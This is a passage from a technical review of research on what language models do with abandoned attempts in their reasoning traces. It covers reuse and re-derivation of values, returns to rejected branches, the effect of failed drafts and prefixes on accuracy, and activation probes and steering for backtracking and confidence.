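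These figures overstate how much the models persist in their mistakes, because they come only from failed attempts and exclude any in which the model corrected its mistake and solved the puzzle. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled the attempts, and one of the researchers agreed with its labels in 92% of 50 attempts. Misreading a picture is also different from choosing a bad method, because a model can switch methods and keep the same misreading. In the second constructed trace of the divisibility problem, for example, both methods ignored the words "not by 15".

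## What does an abandoned approach leave in the text, and is it used again?

An abandoned attempt stays in the trace, so the model can draw on it at every later step. The table lists six things the model can do with a leftover, each with an example from the divisibility problem.

| What the model does | Example |
|---|---|
| Reuses a value correctly | It takes the 66 from the block count as the number of multiples of 15 |
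| Derives a value again | It divides 1000 by 15 a second time and gets 66 |
| Returns to an abandoned branch | After counting multiples, it goes back and finishes the block count |
| Re-enters a rejected branch | It writes that blocks can't work because 1000 isn't a multiple of 15, but later counts hits per block anyway |
| Makes a later method match an earlier answer | It gets 396 from the blocks by forgetting the last ten numbers, then subtracts 137 from 533 to reach 396 again |
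| Carries over a misreading | It overlooks the words "not by 15" and gets 467 by both methods |

Most of the figures on these behaviors come from Li and colleagues' analysis of Qwen3-8B with ARBOR. The branches in that analysis are often smaller than a strategy, so the rates could differ for full changes of method.

### Reusing a result or deriving it again

Nobody seems to have directly measured how often models reuse values from an approach they have dropped. ARBOR isn't well suited to measuring this because it records the reasoning as a tree, which links each result to only one earlier result and so can't show a step that draws on two branches. The final sum in the first constructed trace is such a step, since it uses the 66 from the block count and the 333 and 200 from the count of multiples.

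ARBOR does show how often the model derives a result it already has:

| | ZebraLogic | 24 Game | PlanBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with a repeated derivation | 87% | 69% | 35% |
| Median distance back to the original, in steps | 29 | 70 | 55 |
| Repeats where the model had left the original's branch in between | 32% | 50% | 14% |
| Later work builds on the original | 52% | 67% | not measured |
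| Later work builds on the copy | 19% | 3% | not measured |

In a 24 Game with the numbers 1, 2, 7 and 10, for example, the model noted at step 8 that 10 times 2 is 20, which is 4 short of 24. At step 123 it wrote "For example, 10 × 2 = 20" as if the idea were new.

Li and colleagues conclude that repeating a derivation adds nothing, since later work rarely builds on the copy. But the 3% figure for the 24 Game may partly reflect how their program records copies. It gave the copy its own place in the tree in only 8% of cases for the 24 Game, compared with 38% for ZebraLogic, and it can hardly attach later work to a copy without its own place.

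Repeated checks are even less productive. When the model rechecked a result and nothing the result depended on had changed, it reached a different verdict in 0.5% of cases on ZebraLogic, 0.8% on the 24 Game and 4.9% on PlanBench. These low rates mean that the second check was nearly always wasted, though they are also desirable, because a changed verdict means that one of the two checks was wrong. In one 24 Game, the model checked 8 × (1 + 1 + 1) six times within eleven steps.

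*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found much the same for checks that a model makes after its first full answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers this way, all by fixing the formatting. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

Going back over earlier results may still help when the model uses them for something new. Chen and colleagues sorted 277,534 steps from mathematics traces into 17 categories, one of which covers reviewing or reorganizing earlier results and premises. They report that the share of such steps was more than 4 percentage points higher in correct traces than in incorrect ones. In one of their examples, where the model doesn't review its earlier results, it writes down two conditions for the letter G to appear in the last word of a list but then uses only the first.

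The evidence for this link is weaker than it looks. A table in the same paper gives the difference as 1.1 points. For the 30 traces that people labeled, the interval runs from −6.7 to +9.4 points, so the human labels can't confirm that the difference is positive. The category also includes both results from an abandoned approach and results from the current one, without distinguishing them.

### Going back to an abandoned branch

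Li and colleagues distinguish abandoning a branch, where the model moves on without ruling it out, from rejecting it, where the model writes that the branch can't work. The table covers only branches that could still have led to a solution.

| | ZebraLogic | 24 Game | PlanBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model returned to a branch it had abandoned | 42.9% | 70.7% | 22.0% |
| Model returned to a branch it had wrongly rejected | 21% | 18% | 1.5% |
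| The result it abandoned ended up supporting the final answer | 23% | 4% | 7% |

The model was much more likely to return to a branch it had not ruled out. A written rejection may lead the model to treat the branch as settled, and it seldom checks whether the rejection was correct. The structure of the task probably matters too, since the 24 Game has so few combinations that the model soon comes across an old one again.

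When the model did return to an abandoned branch, it usually did new work there. Its first step after returning was a derivation in 80% of returns on the 24 Game and 64% on ZebraLogic, and it seldom ruled the branch out soon afterwards.

On the 24 Game, the model went back to seven in ten abandoned branches, but only 4% of the results it had abandoned supported its final answer. The puzzles often have several solutions, so the model may have found a different one. Some of the returns may also be miscounted. Reviewers confirmed only about a third of the abandonments they checked, and if the model was still working on a branch marked as abandoned, ARBOR would count its next step there as a return.

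### Re-entering a rejected branch

Sometimes a model rejects a branch and later derives something inside it. This happened in 48% of ZebraLogic traces, typically 12 steps after the rejection, and in 82% of 24 Game traces, typically 79 steps after. The model returned to the branch without comment in 84.2% of cases on ZebraLogic and 96.5% on the 24 Game.

In one logic puzzle, the model showed at step 286 that the person who likes cruises can't live in house 1. About 40 steps later, it listed house 1 as a possibility again without mentioning the earlier argument, and soon had to rule it out a second time.

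The first rejection was usually correct, in 90.6% of these cases on ZebraLogic and 78.1% on the 24 Game. Results from a correctly rejected branch almost never made it into the final answer (1.1% and 0.5%). But when the rejection was wrong, returning to the branch could fix the mistake. On ZebraLogic, a third of the results that the model rebuilt in wrongly rejected branches supported its answer, compared with 2% on the 24 Game.

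The odds of running out of tokens were 1.42 times as high in traces with a re-entry as in other traces of the same length on the same kind of puzzle (interval 1.11 to 1.83). Re-entering may use up the budget, or having no good options left may lead a model both to re-enter and to run out of tokens. The second explanation fits better with another result. Li and colleagues also estimated that, of 441 traces that ran out of tokens on puzzles the model had completed in another attempt, only about 2% would have finished if every repeated step, including the re-entries, had been removed.

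Re-entry became rarer as models grew from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and again from 8 to 32 billion. It is the only one of ARBOR's eleven kinds of failure that declined at both steps.

Returns account for only a small part of the time that models spend on branches that cannot lead to a solution. In 78% of returns to such branches, the model had never ruled the branch out, so keeping better track of rejected branches would not prevent these returns.

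### Candidate answers that later methods match

An abandoned attempt can also leave a candidate answer, which may influence the next method's result. The clearest evidence comes from a simple counting task. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked 205 models to count a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas. The typical model could not count reliably beyond about 50 items.

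They then classified 1,002 reasoning traces (697 wrong and 305 right) with the help of a language model. The traces came from rows near or beyond the length that each model could handle. In 57 of the wrong traces (8%), the model named a value before it had counted anything, and every later check agreed with that value. These checks sometimes included several supposedly independent methods.

If the model adjusts the second method to fit the first answer, agreement between the two isn't even evidence that the arithmetic is correct. In the example with 396, the agreement shows only that 396 was already in the model's context.

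The agreement may come from an internal estimate rather than from the written number. Such an estimate could lead the model to name 36 at the start and also to stop its later counts at 36. Dai and Fan found signs that answers often come from somewhere other than the visible work. In 434 of the 697 wrong traces, the final number could not be derived from what the model had written. One model abandoned its count at 93 and still gave the correct answer, 198.

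A number already in the context can change a model's later count, at least if it comes from the prompt. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, a 2026 paper, compared how many errors six models reported in a passage with and without a number in the prompt. A number that was too low significantly changed the counts of all six models. A number that was too high changed the counts of the four GPT and Claude models but had no clear effect on the two Gemini models. A number from an abandoned attempt may have a different effect, because a model may treat a number from the user as information rather than as its own earlier guess.

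Counting identical letters is also an extreme case, since nothing in the text can help a model find its place again after losing it. In ordinary mathematics, a model can recompute each step, and conflicting answers can both remain in the trace. In the seating problem that Marjanović and colleagues describe, DeepSeek-R1 first found the correct answer, 720, but its second method still gave 240. It did not adjust either answer to fit the other. In its thirteenth cycle, it tried fixing different people's seats, got 2 × 120 = 240 again, and again asked which answer was correct. By then it had derived the wrong answer at least twice, and the repetition could easily look like confirmation.

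### When the correct solution is already there

Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, tested whether models accept a correct solution placed in their trace. They took traces from three open models on 2024 AIME problems and cut them at each "Wait" and "Alternatively". After each piece, they inserted a complete correct solution, introduced by "Alternatively," as if the model had written it, and then let the model continue.

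After a solution was inserted into their traces, the models often kept reasoning for a long time, doubted the solution or dropped it. On one hard problem, none of them confidently reached the answer, 315. In one trace, the model accepted it nearly 3,000 tokens after the insertion, with the words "given the time I have". There were only two cases in which a model started to accept the solution consistently once it had done enough work of its own.

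Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues do not report how often models accepted an inserted solution overall, so their examples may make models look more stubborn than they are. In Liao and colleagues' experiment, a similar model was nearly always right when a correct solution opened the trace. Timing may explain part of the difference, because most of the insertions in the first study came after the model had committed to its own ideas. An inserted solution also differs from a typical abandoned attempt because it is complete and someone else wrote it.

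### Misreadings that survive the switch

Switching methods doesn't correct a misreading if the model works from its own version of the question instead of rereading the original. Checking the arithmetic may not reveal the misreading either. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that only 32.9% of wrong first attempts contained an identifiable false equation. In one of the others, the model multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, though the problem didn't call for multiplying them, and made no mistakes after that.

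In the paper's training data, 47.5% of failures were either wrong plans with correct calculations or misread questions with correct solutions. An automatic detector flagged only 12% of the wrong plans in the test data, compared with 18.3% of the correct traces. Checking a trace for internal contradictions is of little use here, because a misreading may not create any.

Li and colleagues saw the same problem in wrong-answer traces in which ARBOR had found no faulty step. About four-fifths of these traces contained a misread clue or starting position. But misreadings were just as common in the other wrong traces, so they don't explain why ARBOR found no faulty step in these. Neither paper reports how many misreadings began in one approach and persisted after a switch to another.

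Many errors in abandoned attempts do no harm. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 traces that had a correct answer but contained an error. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it before the conclusion. These traces were chosen because their answers were right, so they can't show how often such errors do harm. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) describes a rare opposite case, in which an early misreading led the model into several bad branches. The model eventually corrected itself and reached the right result, but then wrote a wrong final answer.

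### How reuse could be measured

No published study seems to have measured how much models reuse from an abandoned method after switching, so the following procedure is a proposal. A number can appear in both methods without the model having copied it. For example, almost any trace that counts multiples in the divisibility problem will contain 66, whether or not the model tried blocks first. A fair measurement therefore needs fresh traces for comparison, in which the model used the second method from the start.

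1. Collect traces of one question in which the model switches from blocks to multiples. List each value in the abandoned part along with what it stands for, such as "66, the number of full blocks". Leave out numbers from the question itself.
2. Sample fresh traces from the same model at the same temperature. Begin each with the sentence that opened the second method in a switched trace, so that the main difference is whether the abandoned attempt comes before it.
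3. In both groups, find where each value appears in the second method. Record whether the model calculates it there or just uses it.
4. Compare how often the two groups calculate the value.

Here are invented results for the 66, with 100 traces in each group:

| | Switched traces | Fresh traces |
|---|---|---|
| 66 appears in the second method | 97 | 98 |
| The model calculates it there | 40 | 95 |

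The 66 appears equally often in both groups, so counting appearances would suggest that the model reused nothing. But the model skips the calculation far more often when the block count is already in the text. If $p_f$ and $p_s$ are the shares of fresh and switched traces that calculate the value, then

$$\text{reuse} = p_f - p_s = 0.95 - 0.40 = 0.55$$

With independent traces, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way.

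Wrong values are easier to trace because a fresh attempt rarely produces them. Suppose the abandoned attempt miscounts the full blocks as 67. If 30 of 100 switched traces then give 67 as the number of multiples of 15, but only 1 of 100 fresh traces does, the model almost certainly copied the value in most of those 30.

Language models could do much of the labeling in the third step. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) has DeepSeek V4 Pro list the smallest set of earlier reasoning steps that each step needs. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) uses a similar prompt and also has the model score its confidence in each link. Either method could wrongly count a step as reusing an earlier one when the two only happen to contain the same number.

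One can measure this error rate by pasting an abandoned block count in front of a fresh trace and running the labeling model on the result. The fresh trace can't have used the pasted text, so every link the labeling model reports between the two is false. The procedure would still miss some reuse, because a model can take the 66 from the earlier attempt and write out the division anyway.

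## Does an abandoned attempt distort the reasoning that follows?

An abandoned attempt could harm the reasoning that follows simply by staying in the text. To test this, researchers have deleted failed attempts from traces, placed them in prompts, and compared models that start over with models that revise earlier work. Accuracy is usually lower when a failed attempt is in the text. But most of these experiments don't involve a model that switched methods on its own partway through a trace, and the one that comes closest used only traces that ended in a wrong answer.

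### Deleting a failed branch

Feng and colleagues had found that traces with more abandoned work are more often wrong, and wanted to know whether the abandoned work causes the errors. They took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, all on competition mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked where the failed branches began. They then cut each trace at the end of its first failed branch and, separately, at the end of its last, and prepared three versions of the text up to the cut:

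- *Kept*: everything, including the failed branch.
- *Removed*: only the text before the failed branch.
- *Summarized*: the text before the failed branch, plus a short summary of it.

The model continued each version eight times, which made 11,520 continuations in all. The table shows how many reached the right answer.

| Model and branch | Kept | Removed | Summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.89% | 29.42% | 28.14% |
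| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.72% | 23.75% | 22.57% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.05% | 36.41% | 29.51% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.50% | 27.33% | 25.22% |

Removing the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. For R1, replacing it with a summary worked almost as well, so the harm seems to come from the details or length of the failed attempt, not from the information that it failed. For GPT-oss-120B, summarizing the last failed branch also helped, but summarizing the first made little difference. Feng and colleagues conclude that failed branches still bias what current models try next, even after they backtrack.

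The failed branch explains only some of the failures, since nearly two-thirds or more of the continuations still failed without it. Failed branches also don't seem to do steadily more damage as they accumulate. R1 was right 23.75% of the time when it continued from just before a trace's last failed branch, slightly more often than when it continued from immediately after the first (20.89%), even though the text before the last failed branch will usually still contain the first. Useful work between the two branches may have made up for some of the harm.

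### What changes if only wrong traces are edited

Deleting the abandoned branches raised accuracy on these traces. But harmful branches are overrepresented in wrong traces, so the result may not hold for abandoned branches in general.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem when it starts a branch that it later abandons. Half the time the branch helps, perhaps by ruling out a tempting mistake, and raises the chance to 70%. Otherwise it lowers the chance to 30%, so on average the branch makes no difference. But 70% of traces with a harmful branch end up wrong, compared with 30% of those with a helpful one, so 70% of wrong traces contain a harmful branch. In wrong traces, the average chance of success after the branch is therefore 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 70% = 42%. Deleting the branch returns it to 50%, an apparent gain of 8 points.

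More generally, let $m$ be the chance of success before the branch, and suppose that the chance after it has the same average but varies with variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$\text{gain in wrong traces} = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-m}, \qquad \text{loss in right traces} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

where the gain and the loss are the effects of deleting the branch. For R1's first failed branch, this would explain the whole 8.5-point gain if a typical branch moved the chance of success up or down by about 25 points. (This assumes that every trace had the same chance before the branch.) For its last failed branch, the typical change would have to be about 33 points. These are large changes, but not impossible ones.

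The September 2025 version of Feng and colleagues' paper does not report two controls that would help. One is to delete failed branches from correct traces as well. The other is to delete an equally long stretch of sound work from incorrect traces. If deleting sound work raised accuracy as much as deleting failed branches, the gain would come from going back to an earlier point in an incorrect trace, rather than from removing the failed branch in particular.

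### Continuing from partway through a wrong trace

In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to the second control. They took wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model, on 131 mathematics problems. They cut each trace at 10% intervals, from 10% to 90% of its length, without looking for failed branches, and had the model continue 32 times from each cut.

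The model was right 50.3% of the time when it started from scratch and 38.3% of the time when it continued from the first 30% of a wrong trace. Accuracy kept falling as the starting text got longer. Going back to an earlier point in a wrong trace can therefore raise accuracy by about as much as Feng and colleagues' deletions did, even when nobody has identified a failed branch. By the formula above, a 12-point drop corresponds to changes of about 24 points in the chance of success, which suggests changes of this size are fairly ordinary. This is not a clean control, because some of the text after the cuts must have contained failed branches, and the model is much smaller than R1.

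Kim and colleagues designed the experiment to test a training method. They chose 2,147 problems that the model solved almost every time (121 to 127 times out of 128) and collected one wrong trace for each. During reinforcement learning, the model continued each wrong trace from a point where it succeeded about half the time. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same problems without the wrong beginnings raised it only to 40.7%.

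The trained model also recovered better from bad beginnings, losing 6.5 points instead of 12.0 when it continued from the first 30% of a wrong trace. Higher accuracy doesn't automatically bring better recovery. A version trained on new problems of medium difficulty reached a similar benchmark average (44.0%) but lost 16.9 points.

Training also made good beginnings less helpful. The first 30% of a correct trace raised accuracy by 12.1 points after training, compared with 20.0 before. Kim and colleagues call this a mild trade-off, but some trade-off of this kind is hard to avoid. A model that continues from a random sample of its own unfinished traces should be right about as often as when it starts from scratch, so losses on the wrong traces have to balance gains on the right ones. If the model's success depends less on what it has already written, both the losses and the gains will be smaller.

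These cuts fall at fixed fractions of the trace's length, often while the model is still in the middle of a method. The experiment therefore measures how well a model gets out of a bad start, whereas a model that has switched has already left its first method. The results also come from one small model, tested only on mathematics.

### Failed drafts in the prompt

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, put failed attempts in the prompt instead. They use "contextual drag" to mean that a failed attempt in the context pulls later attempts toward similar errors. They tested 11 models on 8 tasks, including competition mathematics, science questions, code and the Game of 24, but ran the proprietary models only on the mathematics. In the main test, they gave the model a problem with one or two wrong solutions and told it to check each solution step by step, judge whether it was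 correct, and then write a correct one.

The table shows results averaged over four sets of competition problems. The last column is from a second test, in which the prompt included repeated statements that the draft's answer was incorrect. Nemotron-32B is an open-weight reasoning model from Nvidia.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | One wrong draft, labeled incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | not tested |
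| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | not tested |
| Nemotron-32B | 76.1% | 61.6% | 70.7% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | 44.1% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |

A single wrong draft lowered the scores of most of the open-weight models by 13 to 16 points, and that of GPT-oss-20B by 33. GPT-5 lost about 3 points and Gemini 3 Pro about 2. The stronger models may be better at ignoring a bad draft, but the problems were also easier for them. Cheng and colleagues kept only problems that the best open-weight models solved some of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of these without a draft. The four sets contain only 60 problems in total, so small differences mean little.

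Correct drafts generally raised accuracy, so the longer prompt doesn't explain the drop. For the two GPT-oss models, the instruction to check the draft explains part of it. Without that instruction, GPT-oss-20B's average accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.1%, recovering about two-thirds of its loss, and GPT-oss-120B's rose from 46.8% to 53.0%. The Qwen3 and Nemotron models scored about the same either way, so for them the draft itself seems to cause the drop.

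Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-oss-20B revise its own answer repeatedly, using each answer as the draft for the next, and accuracy gradually fell. When they instead had the model answer independently several times and took the most common answer, accuracy rose with more attempts.

### Measuring how closely an answer follows the draft

A wrong draft could lower accuracy by disrupting the model's reasoning generally, or it could make the new answer resemble the draft in structure. Cheng and colleagues looked for the second effect in the Game of 24, where every answer is an arithmetic expression that a program can convert into a tree. The numbers are the leaves, and each operation is a node joining the two parts it combines. The *tree edit distance* between two answers is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and relabelings needed to turn one tree into the other.

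Take the numbers 1, 7, 8 and 12, and suppose the draft is 12 × ((8 − 7) × 1), which equals 12. These two answers are both correct:

- 12 × ((8 − 7) + 1) = 24 is at distance 1 from the draft. Relabeling the inner × as + is enough.
- (7 − 1) × (12 − 8) = 24 is at distance 7. Deleting the outer × and the 12 leaves (8 − 7) × 1. Two relabelings turn this into (7 − 1) × 1. Turning the last 1 into 12 − 8 takes one relabeling and two insertions.

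A model that starts from scratch might find either of two solutions. If a draft in the prompt makes it favor solutions like the first, its answers will be closer to the draft on average.

With a wrong draft in the prompt, the models' answers were on average closer to that draft than the answers they gave without one. This was still true when Cheng and colleagues removed the sentence allowing the models to reuse sound ideas, so the models were not just following that instruction.

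As the example shows, a correct answer can still be close to a wrong draft, so a short distance doesn't by itself mean the model failed. The measure also compares only the final expressions, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning that led to them followed the draft. And because Cheng and colleagues report averages, a small shift toward the draft in every answer would look the same as a few answers that copied it outright.

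### When the model knows that the draft is wrong

Labeling the draft incorrect helped most models but did not remove the effect. On the competition problems, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B recovered about half of what they had lost, and Nemotron-32B recovered about 60%. GPT-oss-20B hardly improved, and GPT-oss-120B did much worse with the label than without it. In the Game of 24, answers written after seeing the labeled draft were still closer to it than answers written without a draft were.

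On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, several models did better with a draft labeled as wrong than with no draft. This may be partly because the label rules out one of the options.

Cheng and colleagues then looked at what happened when a model found the error itself, keeping only the responses from the main test in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. On the competition problems, the two Nemotron models now averaged 5 and 9 points above their accuracy without a draft. The Qwen3 models and GPT-oss-120B roughly matched theirs, while GPT-oss-20B was still 20 points below.

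This comparison probably makes recovery look easier than it is. A model may well recognize a wrong draft because it has already found a better answer, so keeping these responses favors the ones that were going well. That makes it more striking that GPT-oss-20B often rejected the draft correctly and still failed to recover.

Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-oss-20B to start from scratch after rejecting a draft. Its average accuracy with a wrong draft rose from about 18% to 27%, still far below the 51% it reached with no draft. It also made less use of correct drafts, a trade-off similar to the one Kim and colleagues found.

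### How a draft differs from an abandoned branch

Contextual drag shows that a failed draft in the prompt can influence a model even when the model has been told to distrust it. But such a draft differs from a branch the model itself abandoned, in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller.

The drafts were finished solutions, often written by a different model, and Cheng and colleagues had removed the thinking text that led to them. A model that abandons a branch usually does so before reaching an answer, and it may write down why. A polished solution with a final answer could well be more persuasive than an unfinished calculation followed by a reason for abandoning it. But the model's own attempt reflects its own habits, so it may be more likely to repeat the same mistake.

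Every draft was also wrong, whereas abandoned work is often correct and can then help.

Finally, a draft in the prompt comes before the model has done any work of its own. Later in a trace, correct work the model has already done may partly protect it from errors. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, a small model that had found the right answer nearly always recovered from a false correction inserted afterward. Cheng and colleagues suggest that failed branches in long traces may cause a similar drag, but leave this for future work.

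### Starting afresh or repairing a failed program

Computer code allows a cleaner comparison, because automated tests can show whether an attempt has failed. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave 378 short programming tasks to small models from the Qwen2.5-Coder family. When a model's first program failed, the model got up to eight more tries, with different information in the prompt. The table shows the share of tasks solved by the end.

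| Information for each new try | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original task | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Also the failed program and a notice that it is wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Also the failed program and the test results | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the error first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The two smaller models did best when they started again with no trace of the failed program. For the largest model, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Giving the models test results did not help measurably more than telling them only that the program was wrong.

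The likely reason is that models often wrote nearly the same program again. When the failed program was in the prompt, 33% to 68% of new attempts were nearly identical to the previous one, compared with 2% to 14% when it was not. Verma also added solved examples of other tasks to the prompt, which had no detectable effect on accuracy. The harm therefore seems specific to the model's own failed program, rather than a general effect of extra code in the prompt.

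The penalty was smaller for models whose first attempts were better. The weakest model, from a different family, solved 20.1% of tasks on its first try and scored 13.8 points lower when it saw its failed program with the notice than when it started afresh. The strongest solved 70.9% on its first try and scored 1.9 points lower. Verma concludes that how much a model loses by sticking to its first attempt depends on how bad that attempt usually is.

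Part of this pattern arises, though, because weaker models have more failures to retry. Per failed first attempt, the loss was 14 to 18 points in the four weakest of the six configurations tested, then 11 and 7 in the two strongest. The loss per failure therefore shrinks only among the better models, and by much less than the overall loss does.

The models wrote these failed attempts themselves, unlike most of the drafts in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. But the attempts were complete programs shown in a new prompt, and the models wrote no long reasoning trace. Starting afresh also differs from switching strategy within a trace, where the failed attempt stays in the text.

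### Search agents after a dead end

A long history of failure might make a model less likely to abandon an attempt. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this with agents, which are models that look for information by calling a search tool. They named the effect after the sunk-cost fallacy, people's tendency to stay with a failing project because of what they have already put into it.

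Each agent searched a small collection of documents about invented people and events. In one question, the agent had to find which organization the curator of a certain event founded. It could find the answer by looking up the event's delegation, but not by looking up its organizing committee. Before the agent started, Xiao and Yu filled its context with ten fabricated searches along the unproductive route. For comparison, they used ten searches on irrelevant documents, matched in format and length. They counted a switch when at least one of the agent's own searches returned mostly documents from the productive route.

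With no earlier searches, all nine models switched every time. After the irrelevant searches, eight still switched every time, and Qwen3-Next switched in 87% of cases. After the dead-end searches, Qwen3-Next switched in only 23.5% of cases, seven other models switched in 83% to 96%, and MiniMax M2.5 still switched every time. Context length can't explain the differences between the irrelevant and dead-end searches, since both histories were equally long.

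In another test, Xiao and Yu described identical dead-end work either as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's, and found no reliable difference in any model. A human-like sunk-cost effect should make agents more reluctant to abandon their own work. It seems more likely that agents get ideas for their next searches from the earlier ones.

This experiment least resembles a switch within one reasoning trace. The history consists of searches rather than reasoning, and the agent did not run those searches itself. The experiment also measures only whether the agent leaves a dead end. It does not measure how the dead end affects the agent's later work.

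Xiao and Yu ran a smaller test in which the first five result pages steered the agents into doing the dead-end work themselves. Many runs ended before the agent got an ordinary result page. Among the runs that reached one, the share of agents that switched ranged from 49% to 99%, depending on the model. Qwen3-Next switched in 96%, far more than after the fabricated history, but only 25 of its 200 runs reached an ordinary page, and there was no matched neutral history for comparison.

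## What happens inside the model before and after a switch?

Deleting a failed branch or adding a failed draft changes the text a model continues from. With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine the computation that produces the next token. They have found internal signals that make a model more likely to reconsider its work, and a point in many traces after which the answer hardly changes. They know much less about what happens inside the model to a method it has abandoned.

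### Reading and changing activations

For each token a language model processes, each of its layers computes a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1-8B) called *activations*, or hidden states. A *probe* is a small separate program trained to predict something from the activations, such as which method the model is currently using.

Researchers also look for a *direction* in the activations that corresponds to some property. They average the activations from text with the property, do the same for text without it, and subtract:

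$$v = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}$$

*Steering* means adding a multiple of this direction to the model's activations while it writes, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the average was (3, 1) when the model was sure of its answer and (1, 1) when it was not. The direction is the difference between these averages, (2, 0). Adding half of it to (1, 4) gives (2, 4), which moves the first number toward the "sure" average and leaves the second unchanged.

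A probe can decode information from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that information, and it may be detecting something other than what it seems to detect. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, while a probe for the model's eventual answer was right only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. A high score on an answer probe can therefore mean that the model is about to write the answer without having settled on it. The pattern reversed for Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions, where the final answer was easier to decode than the next option the model would mention.

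Han and colleagues also replaced the activations from just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. Qwen3.5-4B then named the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases.

The evidence is stronger when probing and steering support the same conclusion. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Steering along the corresponding direction reversed between 7% and 79% of these choices, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new choice. But whether to call a tool is a yes-or-no choice, which is much simpler than choosing a mathematical method.

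### A direction that triggers backtracking

Most research on what precedes a switch concerns backtracking, which includes checks and corrections as well as changes of method. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by further training Llama 3.1-8B. The paper investigates whether the further training created the signal for backtracking or whether the base model already had it.

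Ward and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark the backtracking sentences in 300 of the reasoning model's traces. They then ran the base model on the same traces and recorded its activations 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking event, usually near the start of the previous sentence. They subtracted the average activation to get a direction. Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations made that model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the base model's activations had no such effect. A direction taken from the reasoning model didn't make the base model backtrack either. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 means identical).

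So the base model already represents something that tends to precede backtracking, and reasoning training seems to have taught the model to act on it. Ward and colleagues did not establish what the direction represents. It might be doubt, or a passage that is going badly, but the direction does not simply raise the probability of "wait" or "but".

The direction also works much better for steering than for prediction. It is present throughout the trace Ward and colleagues examined, often where the model doesn't backtrack, and sometimes the model backtracks without it. They suspect it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. They tested only one reasoning model, and they measured the effect of steering by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". Steering could therefore make the model hesitate more without making it try more methods.

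Random token sampling also limits what any probe can find before a switch. A trace that switches at "Alternatively" and one that continues with the same method can have identical activations until that token is drawn, so a probe can at best estimate how likely a switch is.

### Confidence and the decision to stop

In the study that counted answer proposals, Cheng and colleagues also looked for an internal signal that determines whether a model accepts a proposed answer or keeps reasoning, and they suspected it was confidence. After each proposal they inserted the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and averaged the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. They then took 100 proposals with above-median confidence and 100 with below-median confidence, and computed the difference between the two groups' average activations at the end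 of the inserted words.

For comparison, they computed a second direction from the difference between the model's final proposals, after which it stopped, and its earlier ones, after which it continued. I will call the first the confidence direction and the second the commitment direction.

| Model | Backtracking word, confidence direction | Backtracking word, commitment direction | Stated confidence, confidence direction | Stated confidence, commitment direction |
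|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 58.5 | 55.6 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64.5 | 64.1 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74.4 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

Each figure is the difference between steering one way and steering the other. The first two columns give the difference, in percentage points, in the probability that the next word after a proposal is a backtracking word such as "Wait" or "But". The last two give the difference in points on the confidence scale. In Olmo 3, for example, steering toward confidence lowered the probability of a backtracking word by 22 points, and steering away from confidence raised it by 36.

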